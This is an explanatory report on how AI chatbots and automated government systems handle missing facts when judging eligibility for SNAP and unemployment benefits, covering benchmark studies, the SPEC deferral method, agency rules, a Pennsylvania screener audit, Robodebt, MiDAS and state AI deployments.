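Kearney and colleagues say that the questions included all the relevant facts, but some of their examples are rather vague. One describes a member of an American Indian tribe with "limited income and resources" and asks about financial assistance. The model has to decide whether the income is limited enough, and may have to guess. The effect could be larger when an important fact is missing, though they didn't test this.

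In a follow-up, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found that the differences between groups were small. They put 50 of the benefits questions to three other models and recorded the answers, whereas Kearney and colleagues had measured the probability of "yes". Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged 2.22 percentage points and never exceeded 4.86, which is one or two questions out of 50.

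What users had discussed earlier affected the models' answers more than who the users were. Conversations about job searches or writing emails made the models more likely to say that the user was eligible, and conversations about luxuries made them less likely to. Because some groups discuss certain topics more than others, as younger people do with job searches, topics can produce a gap between groups even if the model infers nothing about identity. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions. An applicant who has just asked a chatbot about luxury hotels might do better to start a new conversation before asking about SNAP.

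### Alternatives to a bare guess

The wording of an answer rarely shows that it is a guess. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of their responses to incomplete questions. When they answered, 52% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. Wrong answers contained words such as "might" about as often whether or not the question was complete.

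These were trivia and exam questions, and the researchers told the models to be concise and kept reasoning to a minimum. A benefits chatbot with better instructions could show more of what it is assuming. Suppose Rosa earns $1,732, her brother has no income, and she hasn't said whether they share food. The model has several options besides a flat yes or no.

| Type of answer | What the model could tell Rosa |
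|---|---|
| Conditional answer | "If you and your brother buy and cook food together, you probably qualify. If you don't, your income is $3 over the limit for one person." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you buy and cook your food separately, you probably don't qualify." |
| Probability | "There is about a 30% chance that you qualify." |
| Advice to apply anyway | "You might qualify, and only the agency can decide, so it's worth applying." |

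The conditional answer is the most useful here. It is correct either way, and Rosa can work out which half applies to her without telling the chatbot anything more. It gets unwieldy when several facts are missing, because three yes-or-no facts can produce eight cases, although many of them will lead to the same result. Rosa also learns from it which circumstances would qualify her for the benefit. That could tempt some people to misreport their own, but the rules are already public, and the agency still interviews applicants and asks for proof.

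A stated assumption is shorter and gives the applicant a chance to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested question answering in which a simulated user could correct a wrong answer with little effort. With their method, asking first often had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. This works for Rosa only if the model states the assumption. She knows whether she shares food with her brother, so she can object to "assuming you buy and cook your food separately", but she would need to know the rule to object to "you don't qualify".

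A probability is useful only if it is reliable, and a chatbot has no obvious source for the 30%. Even if the figure is correct, Rosa still has to decide whether 30% is high enough to justify applying, given the effort involved and the size of the benefit. The model could make that comparison for her by adding, "You could get about $211 a month, so I'd apply."

Advice to apply anyway is the right guess for anyone above the cost threshold. If given automatically, though, it has the same flaw as the screener that calls everyone eligible. In the Representative set, it would send people to apply for about 85 benefits they can't get for every 15 they can. The advice works better if the model rules out the clear cases first and includes what the agency will want to know.

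### Arguments for and against guessing

The best argument for guessing is that applicants tire of questions, and one who quits after the sixth of ten may otherwise get no answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes this into account by training assistants to clarify requests within the effort that users choose to put in. A benefits chatbot could likewise give a provisional answer early and improve it if the applicant keeps answering questions.

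Some questions are also sensitive. Toles and colleagues point out that benefits can depend on substance abuse, domestic violence or HIV status. A person may reasonably refuse to discuss these with a chatbot, and may leave if it insists. The model could again give a conditional answer, by explaining that a program exists for people in a certain situation and letting the applicant decide whether it applies. Sometimes nobody in the conversation knows the fact, so further questions would only waste time.

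The main argument against guessing is that a wrong "no" tends to go unnoticed. An eligible household told "no" may never apply, so neither it nor the developer learns of the mistake, whereas an ineligible household told "yes" finds out when the agency rejects its application. A chatbot could repeat the same wrong guess for thousands of people without receiving a complaint. AI systems have also recommended unwarranted denials in unemployment insurance cases, so the risk isn't limited to informal screening.

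Toles and colleagues advise developers to consider the relative harm of a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" and adjust their systems accordingly. An ineligible applicant who is told "You may well qualify, but it depends on whether you share food" loses some time at worst. A wrong "no" can leave an eligible family without food assistance for months, so a model should guess "no" only when it is very unlikely to be wrong, and its answer should include the fact that could change it.

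## Withholding a verdict until the facts are in

A model can defer and name the facts it still needs instead of guessing. Most legal benchmarks can't measure this, because they supply every relevant fact and check only the conclusion. Afane and colleagues made a benchmark that can. The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave them access to the guide it uses to train its adjudicators, the employees who decide contested unemployment insurance claims.

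Unemployment insurance is for people who lost their job through no fault of their own, so a claim often depends on why the job ended. Claimants may not know which facts matter, and an employer may allege misconduct without describing what happened. A model that gives a definite verdict on such a claim is presumptuous, meaning that it answers when it should first get more facts. This differs from overconfidence, which is treating an answer as more certain than the available facts support. A model could correctly put a claimant's chances at 60% and still be presumptuous if it then approved the claim.

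### Four AI systems on 250 Colorado questions

The benchmark has 250 questions about quitting, dismissal for misconduct, availability for work and other parts of Colorado law. Of these, 111 include enough facts to determine the answer. The researchers left one to four decisive facts out of the other 139 (56%), so the right response to those is "inconclusive".

Afane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question. The table shows the percentage of correct responses with a basic prompt, with a detailed prompt that explained when to defer, and with SPEC, the researchers' own method.

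| System | Instructions | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Basic | 84 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 | Basic | 90 | 15 | 48 |
| GPT 5.2 | Basic | 85 | 30 | 54 |
| NotebookLM | Basic | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed | 90 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 | Detailed | 88 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT 5.2 | Detailed | 68 | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SPEC | 89 | 89 | 89 |

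With the basic prompt, the four systems correctly deferred in only about 15% of incomplete cases on average. Sonnet 4.5 answered "ineligible" in 94 of the 139, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Providing the law did not help the systems identify cases that lacked the facts needed to apply it.

A program that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, more than any of the four systems scored with the basic prompt. The wording of that prompt partly explains the low scores, because it told the systems to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and did not mention that they could defer. The 15% therefore reflects how the models respond when someone asks for a verdict, as chatbot users often do, but it understates what the models could do with better instructions.

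### Deciding too early and deferring too often

The detailed prompt instructed the models to check deadlines, thresholds and each statutory requirement, and to answer "inconclusive" and specify what was missing when they lacked critical information. With this prompt, GPT 5.2's correct deferrals rose from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

With the detailed prompt, GPT 5.2 made about 83 more correct deferrals and about 19 fewer correct verdicts. If the lost verdicts all became needless deferrals, the detailed prompt is an improvement unless a needless deferral does more than four times as much harm as a premature verdict. That seems unlikely when the premature verdict is a denial, although a needless deferral makes a claimant without wages wait longer and takes up an adjudicator's time.

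The trade-off can be avoided. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case with the detailed prompt, though it still gave a verdict on more than half of the incomplete ones.

Afane and colleagues also tested GPT 5.2 using the detailed prompt together with five established techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or having several copies of it debate. With these techniques, the model decided more readily. It correctly deferred in 49% to 64% of incomplete cases, down from 90% with the detailed prompt alone, and got 76% to 87% of complete cases right. When the researchers added instructions to look for gaps, accuracy rose to 84–96% on incomplete cases and fell to 50–74% on complete ones. Watanabe and colleagues' warning about mistakes in medical cases had a similar effect on Llama 4 Maverick. Such instructions seem to change a model's willingness to answer more than its ability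 to distinguish complete cases from incomplete ones.

### How SPEC works

In SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), the system must finish a separate search for missing information before it can give a verdict. It uses three agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

1. A retrieval step collects the relevant passages of statute, guidance and case law, keeping the exact wording and drawing no conclusions.
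2. The checklist agent turns them into a list of legal requirements, factors to consider and principles from earlier cases.
3. The fact-checking agent compares each item with the claim. It marks an item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it "unaddressed" and judges whether the gap is critical.
4. The supervising agent reviews both lists and can overrule the fact-checking agent. It considers whether a missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones and whether it could change the outcome.
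5. If no critical gap remains, SPEC gives a verdict. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing.

The agents accept each statement in the claim unless something else in the claim contradicts it. If the claim doesn't mention a fact, they may not assume the answer is "no". A decisive fact also counts as missing if the claimant and the employer disagree about it.

The paper summarizes the idea in a formula. R is the set of requirements, F the facts in the claim, and G the set of gaps:

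G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F}

SPEC should decide only when G is empty.

#### A pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour

In one of the paper's examples, a worker quit on May 15, within a week of the employer cutting their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed budget constraints. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. To get benefits, the worker must show that the cut was unreasonable, that they objected, and that they did not accept the new terms. The table is an illustration made by applying SPEC's instructions to this claim by hand, not a record of the system's output.

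| Checklist item | Relevant facts in the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cut | 29%, to $7 below the bottom of the local range | Satisfied |
| Employer's finances | "Budget constraints", without details | Unaddressed |
| Whether other workers had the same cut and accepted it | None | Unaddressed |
| Whether the worker objected | Quit within a week, but no mention of an objection | Unaddressed |

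The supervising agent now has to decide which gaps are critical. It might infer from the quick resignation that the worker rejected the new terms, conclude that so large a cut was unreasonable whatever others accepted, and let the system answer "eligible". On a stricter reading, the system would answer "inconclusive" and ask whether the worker objected before quitting and whether the employer cut anyone else's pay. Careful adjudicators could disagree about which reading is right. SPEC still requires that judgment, but its list shows an adjudicator which facts the judgment depends on.

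#### Which parts of SPEC matter

Afane and colleagues removed or merged parts of SPEC to see how much each contributed. All versions in the table use Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89 | 89 |
| Same instructions for every question | 86 | 83 |
| One agent does all three jobs | 83 | 75 |
| Checklist and fact check merged | 85 | 73 |
| Fact check and supervision merged | 85 | 70 |

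In the full version, a planning model normally writes new instructions for each question. Replacing these with fixed instructions lowered the score on incomplete cases by six points. The paper concludes that the separate supervisor matters most, because merging it with the fact check lowered the score to 70%. But two agents did no better than one, and the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven cases out of 139, too few to rank the three agents.

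A single agent deferred correctly in 75% of incomplete cases, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.5 with the detailed prompt. Most of SPEC's gain on these cases therefore came before the researchers split the work among agents. A developer who can't afford several model calls per answer could start with a single agent, but would lose some accuracy on complete cases.

The balance between deciding and deferring also depends on the model. With SPEC, Gemini 3 tended to decide and GPT 5.2 tended to defer. An agency that switched to a newer model would have to test the balance again.

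### Weak points in the test

The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones. In real claims, an employer's account may also be vague or contradict the claimant's, and people may dispute whether a fact matters. SPEC has instructions for conflicting accounts, but this benchmark provides little evidence of how well those instructions work.

The researchers used the adjudication guide to help choose which facts to leave out of the questions, and SPEC used the same guide to build the checklist that exposed the omissions. The other systems had the guide too, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But SPEC would probably do worse where no such guide exists, or where an agency keeps it confidential, as Colorado does.

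The detailed prompt told the models to assume that claimants could work, were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the claim stated otherwise. Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, such as those about strikes in SNAP screening. But in a real claim, an adjudicator checks availability and past wages, and either can lead to a denial.

Nobody supplied the missing fact, either. Each case ended when the system answered, and the score reflected only whether it had answered "inconclusive", not whether it had identified the missing fact. This is a serious omission, because Huang and colleagues found that models nearly always detect that something is missing from a logic problem but often can't identify what, and answering the wrong question brings a claimant no closer to a verdict. In a separate Colorado trial, AI drafted questions for adjudicators, which is closer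 to the real task.

Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because a study of unemployment claims found that adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of them. That holds for its advantage over the basic prompts. But if 87% of the benchmark's cases were incomplete, and accuracy on complete and incomplete cases stayed the same, SPEC would be right 89% of the time and GPT 5.2 with the detailed prompt 87%, the same score as always answering "inconclusive". Overall accuracy would then hardly distinguish a useful system from one that never decides anything, so the important measure would be whether a system asks for the right fact.

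Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and may need less help to notice when facts are missing. Anyone can check this, because the benchmark questions are public.

### A checklist compared with determinability

SPEC checks for requirements that the facts don't support, while the test for whether a case is determinable checks for missing facts that could change the verdict. Their results often match but can differ.

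The mother who earns $2,400 a month and whose brother earns $900 has a family that passes the income test whether or not she and her brother share food. SNAP rules define a household partly by whether people share food, so a checklist would include that fact and the fact-checking agent would mark it "unaddressed". SPEC can still reach the right answer if the supervising agent notices that the missing fact doesn't change the result, but this relies on a model's judgment where a program could calculate both results.

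Rules that a household can meet in more than one way cause the same difficulty. A household that is categorically eligible for SNAP skips both income tests, so it doesn't matter that its net income is unknown.

If read literally, the formula would also treat a clearly failed requirement as a gap, because it is "not satisfied", and the system would defer when it should answer "ineligible". SPEC got 90% of the ineligible cases right, so it evidently doesn't apply the formula this way. A developer coding the formula would need three values for each requirement: met, not met and unknown.

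A checklist works better than a program when a rule calls for judgment. A program can't try every possible value for whether a pay cut was "unreasonable", because there is no list of them. Early legal software withheld a verdict when a fact was missing, but experts had to translate every provision by hand, and the software failed on standards such as "unreasonable". SNAP's rules are mostly thresholds and yes-or-no conditions, so it would make sense to calculate where possible and use a checklist for the rest.

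### What agencies must do when facts are missing

A state SNAP agency may not treat a blank on a form as a "no". Under the eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, a household can file an application with only a name, an address and a signature. The agency must then interview someone from the household, and the interviewer must "explore and resolve" unclear and incomplete information instead of just reading the form. USDA tells interviewers to discuss the parts the household left blank and check whether any member is exempt from certain rules.

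The household then has the main responsibility for providing proof, but the agency must help and allow at least 10 days. If the proof doesn't arrive, the outcome depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Proof of income, because an employer won't cooperate and no other source exists | Use the best available information |
| Proof of immigration status, while another federal agency is checking it at the applicant's or state's request | Approve an otherwise eligible person for up to six months |
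| Documents on immigration status that the applicant hasn't provided, with no check pending | Treat that person as ineligible until they arrive |
| Proof that people who live together are separate households | Leave it to those people to prove |
| Proof of an expense that would lower countable income | Decide without the deduction after 30 days, unless eligibility depends on it |

The rule on expenses comes close to testing whether eligibility can be determined without the missing fact. Suppose a father of two receives $2,700 a month in unemployment pay and spends $300 on child care while he trains for a new job. His state applies both income tests and requires proof of child care costs, but he hasn't sent the bill. His housing costs are too low to matter. Without the child care deduction, his net income is $2,483, above the limit of $2,277. With it, his net income is $2,183 and he passes.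 Because his eligibility depends on the expense, the agency can't ignore it and has to treat the application as incomplete. If he received $2,400, he would pass without the deduction, so the agency would approve him and raise his benefit once he sent the bill.

The agency must provide benefits within seven days to households in urgent need, such as those with less than $150 a month in income and no more than $100 in cash and savings. It has to confirm who the applicant is, but it may not delay payment just because other proof is outstanding. In effect, the agency risks a wrong payment to avoid leaving a household without food for a week or two.

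#### Time limits and refusals

If an applicant misses the interview, the agency must tell them they missed it, and must schedule another if they get in touch within the 30 days normally allowed for a decision. It may not deny the application because of the missed interview before day 30.

The agency can deny an application sooner if the household refuses to cooperate, but only if the household is able to do what the agency asks and clearly shows that it won't. When in doubt, the agency has to help instead. Connecticut tells its workers that someone who says they won't be interviewed has refused, but someone who just doesn't turn up has not. A worker also may not blame the household when an employer fails to send proof.

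These protections are temporary, and on day 30 the agency can deny an unfinished application or keep it pending. The household generally gets another 30 days to finish without reapplying, but a state may close the case sooner if the only thing missing is proof. If the household caused the delay, it loses benefits for the month in which it applied. The agency can blame the household only if the agency has done its own part, such as offering help and allowing enough time. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible.

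#### Who may decide, and what software may do

Only state employees hired under merit rules, which are meant to keep hiring free of political favor, may generally conduct SNAP interviews and approve applicants. The eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* encourages states to use volunteers for screening and for help with applications and proof. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, a May 2026 memorandum, said the department was reviewing the merit-staff requirement and invited states to propose trials in which other staff approve applicants.

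USDA's guidance *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to get the department's approval before they use AI. States need only notify the department when they use the bots listed in the guidance, which mostly follow fixed rules. To get approval for AI, a state must explain how it will limit bias, how the system will affect access to benefits, and how it will monitor accuracy. The state must also be able to audit individual actions if a household appeals.

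Several of the listed bots defer in a simple way. In Illinois, for example, a bot processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed, and passes it to a worker if it is incomplete or contains a change. The state has decided in advance which reports are safe to automate, so no language model has to judge whether the facts are sufficient.

In three months, Michigan's AI system checked 17,500 SNAP cases for possible errors before approval, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026). Staff make the decisions, but the state hasn't disclosed how often the system flags correct cases, which can delay families' benefits. The ACLU of Michigan wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

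Medicaid agencies face a similar choice on a larger scale. New work requirements take effect in January 2027, and states must check many adults' eligibility at least twice a year. Six state agencies have committed to using AI for this and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026). The article's two experts, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, suggest letting AI approve clear cases and pass uncertain ones to staff. They advise caution with judgments such as whether an illness "significantly impairs" someone's ability to work. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that states can opt into a grace period until June 30, 2027, which lets them test their systems without denying or ending anyone's coverage for not meeting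 the work rules.

### What this means for a screener that only advises

None of these duties apply to a general chatbot that tells Rosa whether she probably qualifies. USDA addressed its memorandum to state agencies. A state that used a language model on its website to assess eligibility would probably need approval, since the memorandum's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions or recommendations.

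Deferral also works differently outside an agency. When a caseworker defers, the application stays open, someone is responsible for it and a deadline applies. Rosa may close the window and forget about it if a chatbot says it can't tell whether she qualifies, so that reply is useful only if it gives her something to do next.

In most cases the next step should be to apply, even before all the facts are in. SNAP pays from the date of application, and an incomplete form is enough to set that date. If Rosa and her brother are eligible for $211 a month and she spends three weeks finding out what he earns before she applies, they lose about $150. A screener could tell her, "I can't tell yet, because it depends on your brother's income. You can file today with your name, address and signature, and go through the rest at the interview."

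USDA's *Core Requirements* lets agency interviewers concentrate on whatever seems to make the applicant ineligible, as long as the applicant can explain it and ask questions. Before answering "no", a screening model could likewise tell the applicant which fact rules them out and ask about the exemptions that would change the result.

Unlike an agency, a screener doesn't need proof. It can accept the wages Rosa reports, as SPEC does with the facts in a claim. But it should keep what she said separate from what it assumed. She has to sign the application under penalty of perjury, so if the screener assumed that she cooks separately, she should check that before putting it on the form.

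## How a wrong answer keeps eligible households out

If a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible person that she doesn't qualify for SNAP, and she doesn't apply as a result, no agency sends her a notice or owes her a hearing. The answer may stay in her chat history, but nobody at the agency knows about it. Escher and Banovic (2020) point out in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* that people would need to know the full rules to challenge a screener's answer, and those rules are what they came to the screener to learn.

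If Rosa applies and a caseworker makes the same mistake, the agency must notify her of the denial, and she can contest it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair hearings* (2025), a household can get a hearing over any agency action that affects its participation in SNAP, and the state has 60 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide.

Few people use their right to appeal a denial. Colorado denied 65,000 SNAP applicants in 2019, and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2022) found that applicants and recipients appealed in only a small fraction of the cases where an appeal might have been justified. In unemployment insurance, an old Department of Labor pilot in five states suggests that appeals and reconsiderations lowered the error rate for denials based on too little past income by only about 6%. The agencies' own corrections lowered it by nearly 31%, so most of these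 mistakes apparently went uncorrected.

Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm either. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, describes how people who have lost their jobs must still pay for rent, electricity and food while their appeals are pending. But every denial leaves a file, so reviewers can sample the files to estimate how many denials were wrong, which they can't do for people who never applied.

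### Households that think they don't qualify

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Characteristics and Perceptions of Potentially Eligible Nonparticipant Households* covers an early 2001 survey of 1,220 households that appeared eligible for food stamps (now called SNAP) but weren't receiving them. Only 43% thought they might be eligible, while 35% thought they were ineligible, 18% weren't sure, and 4% had never heard of the program. In the same survey, 69% said they would apply if they knew for certain that they were eligible, though people who say they would apply don't always do so.

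Almost two-fifths of the former recipients among these households, and a quarter of the others, thought they were ineligible because an agency had denied them before or someone had told them they probably didn't qualify. Almost half of the people who gave this reason had received that answer more than a year earlier. A lost job or a new baby could have made them eligible since then. A chatbot's wrong answer might likewise discourage a household from applying long after the conversation.

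Besides being old, the survey didn't check eligibility as thoroughly as an agency would, so some of the people who thought they were ineligible were probably right.

Unemployment insurance shows a similar pattern. In 2022, about 3 million unemployed people who had worked in the past year had not applied for benefits, 55% of them because they thought they were ineligible, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023). Many were no doubt right, since people who quit or have worked too little often don't qualify.

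But quitting doesn't always rule someone out, as in the Colorado case of the worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25 an hour. Only 11% of people who had left their jobs voluntarily applied, and 35% of those applicants received benefits. The applicants probably had better reasons for leaving than the people who didn't apply, so the 35% rate doesn't apply to everyone who quit. Still, enough applicants received benefits that neither a person nor a model should assume quitting makes someone ineligible.

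Neither survey measured the effect of a screener. Escher and Banovic note that if people apply despite a negative result, a screener's errors might not matter much. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving eligible people a false "no". But when a state discovers a mistake in its screener, it could fix the mistake for a random half of visitors a week before the rest and compare how many in each group apply.

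### An audit of Pennsylvania's screener

Escher and Banovic devised a way to count a screener's errors without waiting for complaints. In September 2019 they tested "Do I Qualify?", a form on Pennsylvania's official benefits website that covered five benefits.

1. They created 68,983 realistic households, mainly from 2017 census survey data. They estimated a few facts that the survey lacked, such as savings, from other sources.
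2. A script entered each household into the form and recorded the results.
3. A researcher trained in both law and computer science translated the eligibility rules into code, which supplied the correct answers.
4. They compared the two sets of answers, counted wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions separately, and looked for what the misjudged households had in common.

| Benefit | Eligible according to the screener | Eligible according to the audit's code | A fault the audit found |
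|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidized child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | Rejected every household |
| SNAP | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | Counted the wages of schoolchildren |
| Free or reduced-price school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted some families with very high incomes |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 | No total published | Rejected grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 | No total published | Sent people over 65 to the wrong place for insurance |

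The screener missed between 2% and 22% of households eligible for SNAP, depending on how many had certain expenses the form didn't ask about. These expenses can lower a household's countable income, so the researchers wrote one version of the rules that ignored the deductions for them and another that assumed the deductions were always large enough to bring income under the limit. Every household the screener accepted was eligible under both versions.

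One of the families the screener rejected had two parents earning $39,000 between them and a 16-year-old son earning $5,000. The income limit for the four of them was $41,200, and SNAP doesn't count the wages of a schoolchild of that age who lives with a parent. When a researcher changed the son's wages to zero, the screener accepted the family, which showed that its rule wrongly counted those wages. By contrast, it classified a family of five with an income of $828,500 as eligible for free or reduced-price school meals.

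The form also never asked who bought and prepared food together. It treated everyone in the home as one SNAP household, and the researchers made the same assumption in their code. The audit would therefore miss the error in the case of the mother who earns $2,400 and whose brother earns $1,500 but eats separately, even in a state where counting him wrongly excludes her. The audit mostly tested whether the screener applied the rules correctly to the facts it had asked for, so the numbers in the table probably understate the harm from questions it didn't ask.

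#### Applying the method to chatbots

The method suits chatbots because it needs neither the developer's code nor real applicants. It also produces a record, which screening normally lacks, of specific households that anyone can use to reproduce an error. An auditor can use the method again when the rules change or a company updates its model. Repeat audits matter for chatbots, since Simpson and colleagues saw Claude's error rate change within weeks without an announcement.

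An auditor would need to adapt step 2 for a chatbot. A web form asks the same questions every time, but a chatbot may not, so the auditor needs a simulated user who reveals facts only when asked. BeNYfits already combines such a user with hand-written rules. The auditor should also run each household several times, begin some conversations with facts missing, and count deferrals and conditional answers separately from a flat "no". The auditor could then tell whether the chatbot misapplied a rule or failed to ask for a fact.

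### Two systems that filled gaps with averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system show what can happen when an agency automates an assumption about missing facts. Agencies used both to look for people who had supposedly been overpaid, not to screen new applicants, and neither system used a language model.

#### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and some other benefits report their income every two weeks. From 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which showed only a person's total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. If the totals didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips or other proof, the system spread the income in the tax records evenly over the two-week periods.

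Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that this person owed money back, as if they had failed to report A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits.

The same annual total can come from many patterns of fortnightly income, and only some of them produce a debt. The total alone couldn't establish whether a recipient owed money, but the system assumed income was spread evenly and left the recipient to disprove it, sometimes years later. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million.

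#### MiDAS

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how Michigan made almost the same mistake with unemployment insurance. The state's MiDAS system averaged a worker's quarterly earnings across all the weeks in the quarter, so people who honestly reported no earnings after losing a job appeared to be lying.

MiDAS also automatically found people guilty of fraud if they didn't answer a questionnaire within ten days. It posted the questionnaire to their online accounts, but many had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't write or call to tell them about it. After a fraud finding, the agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after the deadline.

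Published figures on MiDAS seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40,000 | People accused from October 2013 to August 2015 with no human involved | Gilman |
| 93% of more than 22,000 | Fraud findings that were wrong, among those the state had reviewed by 2016 | Gilman |
| More than 34,000 | Wrong fraud findings | Escher and Banovic |
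| 44,000 | Fraud cases the state had reversed by August 2017 | News report cited by Gilman |
| 3,000 | People linked to a $20 million settlement in 2024 | Michigan Public |

The 93% figure applies only to the cases in the first review. If 34,000 of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, the overall error rate was about 85%. The 44,000 reversals can't all come from those 40,000 findings; the state's later review also covered cases in which staff played some part. Michigan Public describes the 3,000 as the people wrongly accused, but the other counts are more than ten times as high, so that figure fits only the settlement.

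The number of bankruptcies is unclear. Gilman cites different news reports for "more than a thousand" and "over 11,000". Michigan Public also reports more than 1,000, so the lower figure is safer.

A chatbot could easily turn away an eligible household by averaging its income over the year. Suppose a mother of two says she made $36,000 this year. The model divides by 12, gets $3,000 a month, and tells her she is just over the SNAP limit of $2,960. If she earned all $36,000 by September and now receives $1,600 a month in unemployment pay, that answer is wrong. The model should ask what she receives now.

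### What the SNAP payment error rate leaves out

States will soon have a strong financial reason to avoid SNAP payment errors. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits themselves, but from October 2027, under the July 2025 law, a state's share of that cost will depend on its payment error rate, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026).

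| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

For the first year, a state can use its rate from fiscal year 2025 or 2026. Missouri's 2025 rate was 8.7%, which would cost it about $150 million a year. Only nine states were below 6%. States with rates of at least 13.34% get a delay until fiscal year 2029 or later. The national rate was 10.62%, according to Blake.

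The SNAP payment error rate does not count wrongful denials. Reviewers sample households that receive SNAP, add up the overpayments and underpayments, and divide by the total benefits paid. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from the association of state human services agencies, lists application denials among what the rate doesn't measure. It also gives a tolerance of $58 a month, and smaller discrepancies don't count.

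If Rosa and her brother should get $211 a month and the agency pays them $150, the $61 difference counts as an error. If the agency wrongly denies them, the payment error rate doesn't change. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that denied every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero. This measure sets the cost of a wrongful exclusion in the earlier formula to zero, so a state that cared only about its rate would approve a household only when it was certain the household was eligible.

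USDA measures wrongful denials through the case and procedural error rate, but the new cost sharing isn't based on that rate. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, the rate was 44.5% in fiscal year 2023, but it also counts late or unclear notices, and the decision itself was wrong in only 17% of cases. FRAC is therefore mistaken to read the whole rate as the share of eligible people whom states turned away. The rate also misses some people who were wrongly denied. FRAC says a denial counts as correct even if the applicant couldn't reach a caseworker for the required interview.

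States can lower their payment error rates by training staff and writing clearer forms, or by demanding more proof, which some eligible households won't manage to provide. SNAP enrollment fell by nearly 5 million people in the year to March 2026. This drop doesn't show how many eligible people lost benefits, because the same law also tightened the work rules and narrowed eligibility.

### How states use AI in 2026

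Most of the AI that states are buying for SNAP checks for errors in cases that caseworkers are already handling. A smaller group of projects uses AI to answer questions from the public, which is closer to screening.

| State | What the AI does | Cost and status |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Flags possible errors before staff approve a case | In use |
| Nevada | Scores cases by their risk of error, so staff can check the riskiest first | About $1 million, in use |
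| West Virginia | Uses the same product as Nevada | Nearly $900,000, expected to be fully running in early 2027 |
| Florida | Is meant to reduce the SNAP error rate | $4 million approved |
| Several states | Chatbots answer questions about Medicaid eligibility | Being introduced |

The SNAP details are from Blake's November report, and the information on Medicaid chatbots is from Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Florida's project is hard to classify because Blake describes machine learning to reduce errors, while Axios describes a system that checks a person's SNAP eligibility. These uses carry different risks, so it would help if Florida said which it means.

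#### The case for flagging errors

States want to avoid the new costs and don't have enough staff to double-check every case. Michigan officials told legislators that their system had reviewed far more cases in three months than a team could in a year. It found about $150,000 in possible errors. Blake attributes that sum to all 17,500 reviews (about $9 each), but Michigan Public attributes it to about 1,500 ($100 each). The total doesn't show how many of the possible errors were real.

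Nevada's supplier, SAS, reports that its system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months. The state says the system hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays.

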